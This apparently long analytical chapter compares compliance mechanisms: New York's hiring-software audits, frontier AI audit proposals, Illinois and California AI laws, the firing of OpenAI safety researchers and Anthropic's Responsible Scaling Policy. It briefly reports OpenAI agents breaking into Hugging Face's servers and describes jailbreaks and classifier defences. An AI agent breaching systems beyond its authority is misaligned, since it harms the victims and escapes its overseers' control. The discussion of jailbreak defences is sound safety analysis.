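Gujarat's auditors compared their readings with legal limits. Whether a plant needed an audit depended on facts the board could check, such as what it made and how much waste water it discharged, though some plants still failed to file an audit, usually claiming that the scheme did not cover them. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires audits of hiring software but sets no limit for the results, and it leaves employers to decide whether they need an audit.

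The law is meant to address the risk that software for scoring or ranking job applicants will reject women or ethnic minorities more often than others. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that the software will assess them.

The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who get through to the next stage, and then calculates

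impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

Suppose the software selects 30% of men and 21% of women. The impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The auditor repeats the calculation by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of sex and ethnicity. If the software gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

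Local Law 144 does not require any particular ratio. An employer whose software selects women at a third the rate of men complies by publishing that figure, although it may be breaking other laws. The audit does not cover discrimination by age or disability, or test whether the software picks good employees. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

### Which employers the law covers

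The law applies only where software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. So two employers can use identical software, but only one may need an audit. An employer can avoid the requirement by deciding that the score counts for no more than the recruiter's opinion. Writing that into a hiring policy takes almost no effort, and outsiders cannot see whether busy recruiters follow it.

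In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were obeying the law. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The figures do not show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because an employer might have nothing on its website for several reasons, only some of which are violations. It might not use hiring software, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its software was not covered. It might be waiting for an auditor, or have an audit that it preferred not to publish. It might send its notices to candidates by email, or have put everything on a page that the students could not find. Wright's team called this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders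 can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published audits look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several also had clients who had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit.

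The cost model explains why a lawyer might advise this. The maximum fine is $1,500 per day, or $547,500 for a full year, and the chance of paying it has been close to zero. Rejected applicants or the federal government could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence in a discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more. The law was meant to expose discrimination, but the employers with the worst results have the strongest reason not to publish them.

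Later evidence is similar. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, which included only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

Other employers responded by giving up the software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes companies that did this even though the city was not enforcing the law. One employer told Wright's team that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. This may or may not have been good for applicants, since human recruiters can also be biased and employers don't have to audit them.

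Wright and colleagues still see some value in the law, which they think is most likely to help by making employers pause, measure what their software does, and discuss whether they need it. The planning duty on toxic chemicals in Massachusetts seems to have worked in a similar way.

### How the city enforced it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The department also relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The figures are from DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*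 (2026), a law firm's summary for its clients.

Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Their firm sells bias audits, so it gains if employers worry about enforcement. The department had access to the city's technology office but made little use of its expertise. Like the inspectors at American meat plants, it could see that a document existed but had trouble judging its quality.

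All 32 companies the department checked had published an audit. Wright's team had understood the law to give the department no power to seek out employers that hadn't, but the comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violators without a complaint or to investigate all the possible violations the comptroller had found. Its first argument is weak because a missing audit does not prove non-compliance, so an agency that does not look for violations will not find evidence that they are widespread, even if they are.

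Under a better law, a missing report would be evidence that an employer had not complied. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and making employers file their audits in one public register. This would be harder to evade than the current rule, though some employers would have to pay for audits of scores that their recruiters mostly ignore.

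They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, but it would have to allow for sample size, or small employers would fail by chance. If 50 men and 50 women apply and the software gives everyone the same 30% chance of being selected, the women's ratio would still fall below 0.8 in nearly a quarter of audits.

### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

Outside assessments of AI companies have mostly relied on publicly available information and products. When a company gives an outsider more access, it usually does so under a private contract that lets it influence what the outsider examines, when, and what is published. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something more like a financial audit. Independent experts would use confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its practices with relevant standards.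 Several contributors work for organisations that already test AI models, so they know the work well but may also gain from more demand for it.

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular AI system | Yes, the best current practice |
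| AAL-2 | More confidential information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well as in its models | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again | The full range of the company's relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions | The same, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and say the most advanced ones should reach AAL-2 soon. Only AAL-4 would rule out significant deception, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level. Anyone reading an AI audit today therefore has to accept some risk that the company misled the auditor.

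Auditors need more access as the level and scope of an audit increase. This can include a model's inner workings, details of its training, records of decisions and of how the company divides its computing power, and interviews with staff. For the consent rule in the release example, an auditor who sees only the policy and the finished model can confirm that the policy exists and that the model passes some tests. With access to the decision records and interviews with the second team, the auditor can also find out whether that team has ever refused a release and what happened when it did.

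The proposal is to audit the company as a whole, to avoid what it calls an "abstraction error", which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from a test of one part. For example, a model can pass every test even if the company protects it poorly against theft. A developer can also change a model or the software around it within days, so each finding should state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. Some checks would run continuously, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review.

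### Who chooses the auditor

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose their financial ties to developers. People would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A new body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would be able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

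Some of this resembles Gujarat's old system, in which auditors invented readings despite certificates, limits on repeat business and a penalty for false reports. Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. The proposals to pay auditors differently and to oversee them are much closer to the arrangement that worked, but they are also the least developed.

Illinois has enacted a simpler version. Its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large AI developers, but Illinois went further by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement starts in January 2028 and applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

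This test of coverage is harder to dispute than New York's because it depends on two numbers rather than on how a company describes its decisions. But outsiders cannot easily check how much computation a developer uses, and a developer that learned to build an equally dangerous model with less could fall outside the law.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the results. The auditor needs proven competence, including experience of working with experts on the safety of such models.

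| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Brundage and colleagues | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | Not settled, but no shopping for leniency | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | Alternatives to the company needed | The developer |
| How the fee is set | By negotiation | Flat, later linked to accuracy | Not settled | By negotiation, but not tied to results |
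| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, in theory | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | A new oversight body | No routine check |

The Illinois act is closest to the old Gujarat system that failed. An auditor whose fee does not depend on this year's findings still hopes for next year's contract. The act also does not limit how long a developer can keep the same audit firm, while even the old Gujarat rules had such a limit.

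There are some reasons to expect better of AI audits. An Illinois audit report must name everyone who worked on it and carry the lead auditor's signature, and the developer must publish it, with redactions. Duflo and colleagues think auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with only a few large firms, but say recent American experience shows this is not enough. But the small number of AI companies may make matters worse, because an auditor with few clients depends more on each one. If all clients are equally valuable, losing one of 15 cuts an auditor's income by about 7%, while losing one of four cuts it by 25%.

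The full Gujarat treatment would be difficult to copy, because few people are qualified to audit an AI company and auditors need time to learn how one works. Assignments would probably need to last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complicated businesses. Other parts would be easier to copy. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the act, so it could collect auditors' fees the same way and assign auditors from an approved list.

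Repeating the measurements may be easier for AI than for factories. A factory's smoke changes from week to week, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model. A second team could then rerun a fifth of the auditor's tests on that copy. Judgements about a company's management are much harder to check this way.

### Access and secrets

AI companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, could run the model without its safeguards. Test results that show how a model could help someone build a weapon may themselves be dangerous. Every extra person with access is another target for hackers and foreign spies.

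Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers, and specialists they hire to break into their computers. They suggest that a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality. If no outsider can see something, an AI system might summarise it, but the auditor would need a reason to trust the summary. The Illinois General Assembly took a similar approach, giving auditors access to everything reasonably necessary but letting the developer make them work on site and restrict them from taking notes or copies.

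These restrictions make audits harder to check. The false readings in Gujarat were discovered because somebody else took the same measurements. But if an audit leaves no notes or copies, a reviewer has little to examine except its conclusions. The obvious solution is to let the reviewer into the same room, which means trusting a few more people.

The objection is strongest against AAL-4, since an auditor who wanted to rule out deception would need to see almost everything. It is much weaker against AAL-2, because an auditor needs documents and interviews, but not a copy of the model's weights, to find out whether managers overruled a safety team.

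Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. Under the Illinois act, a developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the published report as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. But the developer decides what to redact, and the copy it must give the state's emergency management agency and attorney general is redacted too. The officials who would bring a case may therefore know little more than the public.

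### Auditing a weak rule

An auditor can report a breach only where a rule exists. The Illinois audit covers compliance with one section of the act, which requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, and risks from using its models internally. The act does not specify how low the thresholds must be or which safeguards are good enough. A developer with lax thresholds can pass the audit by describing them accurately and keeping to them.

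An auditor could have reported that Grok Code Fast 1 broke xAI's 2025 framework, but would struggle to find a breach of the vaguer version of June 2026. Auditing may even encourage companies to make their commitments vaguer, because an auditor might find that they broke a precise one. In Illinois, a developer can be penalized up to $1 million the first time it fails to follow its own framework and up to $3 million after that. These sums are small for such companies, but a public finding that a company broke its safety promises could do more damage, and making vague promises avoids both the penalty and the finding.

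The act partly protects against this. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so any weakening would at least be visible. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge of them have real authority. This is the most promising part of the audit because it addresses structural risk, which a developer cannot remove by rewording its framework.

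Even an audit against weak rules can show outsiders whether a company does what it says. But customers and politicians may mistake a clean report for evidence that the company's models are safe.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors judge a company against the best practice in its industry as well as its own policies, and choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. An auditor could then report that a threshold was too lax even if the company had kept to it. This standard is better, but it makes the choice of auditor more important. Gujarat's auditors only had to compare numbers with fixed limits, and many still cheated when the plants chose their own auditors. An AI auditor judging whether a company's safeguards are good enough has far more room to be lenient, and nobody can prove that leniency by measuring again ten days later, as was possible in Gujarat.

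## Complaint channels: American employers and AI companies

An auditor depends on what a company is willing to show, but the company's own staff often know about a problem before anyone writes it down. A complaint channel lets them report it to somebody who can act. A company can easily fake one by publishing a policy that welcomes complaints and then ignoring them or punishing the people who make them. American employers have run such channels for discrimination complaints for decades, and sociologists have studied the results.

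### How complaint procedures became evidence of fairness

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, religion or national origin, but Congress did not specify what they had to do to comply. Discrimination is also hard for outsiders to detect, since a manager who passes over a black candidate can usually give some other reason. Employers responded by creating anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures that they could present as evidence of compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this *symbolic compliance*, in which an organisation adopts the visible signs of obeying a law whether or not it treats people any differently.

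The Act did not require grievance procedures. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, followed personnel practices in 52 organisations and concluded that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary treatment of workers look illegitimate. Formal grievance procedures then spread to non-union employees.

Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these procedures partly as protection against lawsuits. In *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999), Edelman and two co-authors argued that this advice helped to make itself true. Employers adopted the procedures to save money and to signal that they were complying, and judges then adjusted their idea of fair treatment to include what employers commonly did. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could often escape liability for a supervisor's harassment if it had taken reasonable care to prevent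 and correct it and the victim had unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure. (The defence fails if the supervisor fired or demoted the victim.)

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, looked for this change in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished judges who only mentioned an employer's procedures from judges who deferred to them, that is, who inferred fair treatment from a procedure's existence without asking whether it worked. Deference grew over time, and was most likely when the worker had little power and when the judge had to rule on something about the employer that nobody could observe directly.

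The sample includes only disputes that ended in a judge's decision, which most disputes never reach. If employers with poor procedures became more likely to settle, judges would have seen better procedures over time, and some of the extra deference would have been deserved. A complaint procedure can also be worth having because it is much quicker and cheaper for a worker than a lawsuit. But judges cannot tell whether a procedure is good without examining it.

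Judges' deference to grievance procedures changes the cost model because having a procedure lowers the employer's expected penalty. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employer has a 30% chance of losing a discrimination case that would cost it $1 million. The expected loss is $300,000, so it is worth spending $250,000 to reform promotions and remove the discrimination. If a $20,000 grievance procedure impresses judges enough to cut the chance of losing to 10%, the employer's expected cost without the reform falls to $120,000, including the procedure, and the reform is no longer worth its price.

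In a comment on Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec identified three conditions that contribute to symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and intermediaries who interpret the law for organisations. She had financial regulation in mind, but much of the new law on frontier AI also meets these conditions.

### Which measures changed who became a manager

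Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, compared seven diversity practices that employers had adopted. They used the share of women and black people in management, which is easier to measure than discrimination. They took the annual workforce reports that larger American employers file with the government and interviewed personnel managers about when each workplace had introduced each practice. The final panel covered 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 25 years of data per workplace.

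Three of the measures made somebody responsible for progress. An employer could appoint a committee or a full-time member of staff, or write an affirmative action plan, which sets goals for fair representation. During the years of the study, the government required federal contractors to write such a plan and put an official in charge of it. Employers used diversity training and "diversity evaluations", which rate managers on their record, to try to reduce managers' bias. They used networking and mentoring programmes to try to give women and minorities the contacts that white men already had.

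The table shows the estimated change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group, averaged over the years a measure was in place. The odds are the group's share of managers divided by everyone else's share. "Unclear" means the change could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
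| Affirmative action plan | +9% | Unclear | +4% |
| Networking programme | +8% | Unclear | −9% |
| Mentoring programme | Unclear | +24% | Unclear |
| Diversity evaluations | +6% | Unclear | −8% |
| Diversity training | Unclear | −7% | Unclear |

Some of these percentages describe small changes. In the average workplace that set up a committee, the estimated share of managers who were black women rose from 1.4% to 1.8%, and the share who were white women rose from 23.0% to 26.2%. Still, only the committees and the full-time staff were associated with clear gains for all three groups.

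Employers did not favour the measures that worked best. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces offered diversity training, while 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff. Four-fifths of the training programmes covered the legal side of diversity, so employers probably had lawsuits in mind. Training usually takes a few hours of a manager's year and doesn't change how the company promotes people.

Written rules did no better. With each additional formal personnel policy, such as hiring guidelines or job descriptions, the odds for black women and black men were about 1.5% lower. Outside pressure seems to have helped more. The odds for white women were about 15% higher after a workplace's first discrimination lawsuit, and the odds for black men were about 8% higher after its first government compliance review.

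### Why authority differs from a policy

A policy adds one more aim to the many that a manager already has, and the others usually come with deadlines and sales targets. Kalev and colleagues argue that a goal tends to be neglected when everyone shares responsibility for it and it is nobody's main job. A person whose job is to watch promotions will notice that a department has promoted no women for three years, ask its manager why, and raise the matter again if the answer is poor. That person also needs authority, because an official without resources and access to top management could do little more than circulate the policy. The federal rule on affirmative action plans at the time required the official in charge to have both.

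Putting someone in charge also seems to make other measures work better. Training had no clear overall effect on the odds for white women, but its estimated effect was about 14% more favourable in workplaces where someone was in charge. A plausible reason is that this person could check whether managers did anything differently after the course.

The study compared each workplace with itself over time, which rules out the explanation that committees appeared mainly at firms that had always cared about diversity. But it was not an experiment, so another change at the firm could explain the results. A new chief executive might appoint a committee and also promote more women, and the committee would then get credit for the executive's decisions. The personnel managers also had to date events from up to 30 years earlier, although the results held when the researchers used only the years from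 1990. The government counts almost everyone above first-line supervisor as a manager, so its figures cannot show whether women and black people reached the top jobs.

A regulator should be especially careful about inferring that mandatory committees would bring the same gains, because most of the employers with committees had chosen to set them up. If the law required a committee everywhere, some employers would appoint one that never met, much as operating teams in Ontario ticked boxes on a checklist. The affirmative action plan was the only one of the seven measures that the government required of many employers, and it came with smaller gains than the committees did.

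Later research mostly agrees. Kalev and Dobbin, in *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, tracked more than 800 firms and found that "paper" policies often had adverse effects, while task forces, mentoring and recruitment led by managers worked very well. The case against training now has experimental as well as observational support. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) cite a large field experiment in which training reduced measured bias in some groups but did not necessarily reduce discrimination.

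None of this research tested complaint channels at AI companies, where the danger is a harmful model and the person complaining may have nothing personal at stake. But the mechanism should carry over. A complaint needs a recipient with the time to investigate it and the power to act on it.

### Whom California's law protects

SB 53, the California law that makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks, also protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for reporting one. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion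 of damage in a single incident.

The employee has to report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list.

Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The final law does not cover an engineer who trains models but has no safety duties, or an independent contractor who tests them. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking. But much of what might alarm an AI engineer is legal, and the new law's protection matters most for reports of those legal dangers.

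Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Every month, the company must tell the person who made the report how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

This is better than a policy alone, since a manager cannot simply ignore a complaint. A company could still reply "under review" every month, and everyone who receives the complaint works for the company or sits on its board. The law requires only a "reasonable" process. If judges come to accept the existence of a complaint channel as evidence that a company takes safety seriously, Edelman's account of the civil rights cases will apply here.

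The rule on evidence is stronger. An employee who sues has to show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Written policies cannot meet that burden if the company's records do not support its explanation.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI let two outside groups examine its internal records. They were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators more access.

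About three weeks later, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said at first that its own investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told NPR that the researchers had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question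 the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) notes that the company still had not disclosed its specific reasons.

The researchers gave their account in a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October, and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni state that he did this with the knowledge of board members and senior executives,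 and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

OpenAI said it fired Wang for accessing an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports from later in the month that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. It also describes a letter to Altman from 20 Democratic members of Congress, who asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. The members wanted answers by 13 November. They also wrote that two employees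 had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face breach, and that the executives had replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

### What outsiders can infer

The two accounts may describe some of the same conduct. OpenAI could regard a message to METR as a breach of policy, while Korbak could regard it as a normal part of the investigation. This could have happened because, according to the researchers' letter, internal policies were "being developed in real time" during the investigation. The use of disappearing messages does not resolve the dispute, because people use them to guard against hackers as well as to hide leaks, and the deleted messages might have supported either side.

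Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the researchers broke a rule or, if they did, whether that was OpenAI's real reason for firing them. A company can use a genuine breach as a pretext, and the usual way to find out is to compare similar cases. If OpenAI had only warned a salesperson who showed a customer equally sensitive material, firing a safety researcher would look like retaliation, whereas firing both would make its explanation much more convincing. Only someone with access to the personnel files can make that comparison.

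It is easier to judge how the dismissals could affect the remaining staff. An employee who sees OpenAI fire METR's main contact, and hears no specific reason, may well tell METR less, even if OpenAI was entirely in the right. The three researchers say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, but the researchers are not neutral, and such silence is hard to measure from outside.

In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. Agreeing requires very little of the company. According to the researchers' letter, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like" access. Providing that access would require much more, and METR could say publicly whether it had received it.

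Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. SB 53 might not have changed much in this case. All three researchers probably had jobs it covers, but it does not protect disclosures to METR or Redwood. The researchers also say they were doing their normal work, not reporting a danger.

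### Features that are harder to fake

Many AI companies already have policies and staff to write them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. Awareness of responsible AI had grown, and companies had adopted more guidelines and software tools, but staff often lacked the training and organisational support to use them well. The review calls for regulation that puts substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance.

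That conclusion agrees with the research on diversity, but the evidence for it is weaker. Most of the studies were interviews, and only two used controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what frustrates workers than of which measures prevent harm. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, part of a company that regulation would affect.

A company can meet a requirement to promise not to retaliate just by publishing a document. Protected contact between its staff and outside evaluators would be harder to imitate, if a written agreement set out who may talk to the evaluators and about what. The company could still undermine this by appointing contacts who know very little, so the evaluators would need to choose some of the people they speak to.

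A standard could also require that complaints go to a recipient outside the management line who can see documents and interview staff. At OpenAI, this might be the Safety and Security Committee, which can already halt a release. The three researchers wrote to it only after they had lost their jobs. A stronger rule would require the company to show such a body its evidence before firing anyone who works on safety, unless it has to cut off that person's access at once. This would delay some justified dismissals, and the body would need its own staff.

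In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies give safety staff senior roles and reward persistent critics. They list symbolic compliance and easily gamed standards among the hazards that precede disasters. They reason from well-known accidents such as the loss of the Challenger. These cases show that ignoring critics can be disastrous, but they don't show how often critics raise false alarms.

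Companies could also report how many complaints led to a change and how many of the people who complained still worked there a year later. These figures would be more useful than the number of complaints, because a company with none might be very safe or might have employees who are afraid to complain. A company with only a few complaints a year would have to combine several years of figures to avoid identifying anyone. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised totals of the whistleblower reports the office reviews, but developers need not publish anything about the complaints they handle themselves.

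### Why companies need some secrecy

Employees who talk to outsiders can create the same security risks as giving auditors access, and details of an unreleased model can help competitors. The records of the Hugging Face investigation presumably also contained information about the victims. Executives' email includes salaries, medical leave and legal advice, and an employer has to be able to dismiss someone who reads it without permission.

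Overly broad protection for complaints also invites misuse. Someone who expects to be fired for poor work could file a safety complaint first. The members of Congress asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, but taken literally, that promise would protect an employee who posted instructions for disabling a model's safeguards. SB 53 deals with this by protecting only certain disclosures to certain recipients. Its list of recipients could be expanded to include approved evaluators who have agreed to keep secrets, which would add far less risk than protecting disclosures to anyone.

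Clear rules would help both sides. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Writing such rules takes little effort, and a company could make them so strict that every useful conversation would break them. But if Korbak had had written rules on what he could tell METR, OpenAI could have named the one he broke, or he could have shown that he broke none.

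## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

xAI's limit on lying was so lenient that its leading model passed without further work. In 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had tried a much more demanding kind of standard. It published a policy that seemed to oblige it to stop developing more capable models whenever it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it gave up that promise. The employee who led the change argued that the strict version had begun to distort the company's safety work, while critics saw a company dropping a promise just before it became expensive.

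### The 2023 design

The Responsible Scaling Policy was the first frontier safety framework. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments, which required specific safeguards once a model reached a given capability threshold. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and regularly tested how close its models were to each threshold. If a model was about to reach one before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training or release until they were.

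ASL-3, the level for the bioweapons threshold, combined a deployment standard, which covered misuse by users, with a security standard, which covered theft of the model's weights. ASL-4 would have had to protect against much stronger attackers, including states, but Anthropic never defined it clearly.

This design looks hard to satisfy cheaply. If the safeguards are late, the company falls behind its rivals, and writing a better document won't help it catch up. The weak point is that Anthropic set the thresholds, ran the tests and decided what the results meant.

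The policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the much broader second version, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, and it would then press the US government to regulate. Several companies were building similar models, so this situation was fairly likely to arise.

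Some of the policy's detailed rules proved too rigid within a year. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model to do its best. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well. The missing techniques mattered more than the delay because a test that fails to draw out a model's abilities makes the model look further from a threshold than it is. An outsider who checked only the dates would have found the trivial delay but not the missing techniques.

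### Resistance to jailbreaks

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy. In February 2026 he published a long account of the good and the harm the old policy had done. He is not neutral, because he was defending his own rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, but he saw closely how people inside the company behaved.

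He considers resistance to jailbreaks the policy's clearest success. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Anthropic's researchers built Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons, largely because of pressure from the policy. Engineers also had to fit the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked and judge requests for exemptions. Other companies that offer Claude on their platforms had to apply the same rules. This work required busy people in several departments to cooperate, which was easier to insist on when the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal.

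A written report on the ASL-3 safeguards was also useful. When staff proposed changing a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. A document can evidently restrain people if they expect to answer for it in public, as nobody did with the Nimrod safety case. Karnofsky remains unsure whether this one kind of misuse deserved so much effort.

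A later disclosure makes the success look less complete. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapons filters had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. The gap must have opened by September 2025, when the strict policy was still in force. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the added danger was probably modest, but Anthropic changed its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". Many departments had worked on the filters, but nobody had checked every way people could reach a model.

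### Which thieves the security standard covered

The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to strengthen its security work and concentrate on protecting model weights. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data can leave the company's computers. In a hypothetical case where a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief who can send out a gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes to copy them. At 10 megabytes per second, copying them takes about 28 hours, and somebody may notice in that time.

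Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it drew effort away from duller work that would have protected the company against many other kinds of attack. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor similarly neglected work that earned no bonus.

Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required Anthropic to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them. Until May 2025 the text suggested that it did, since the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, and on 22 May it activated the ASL-3 protections.

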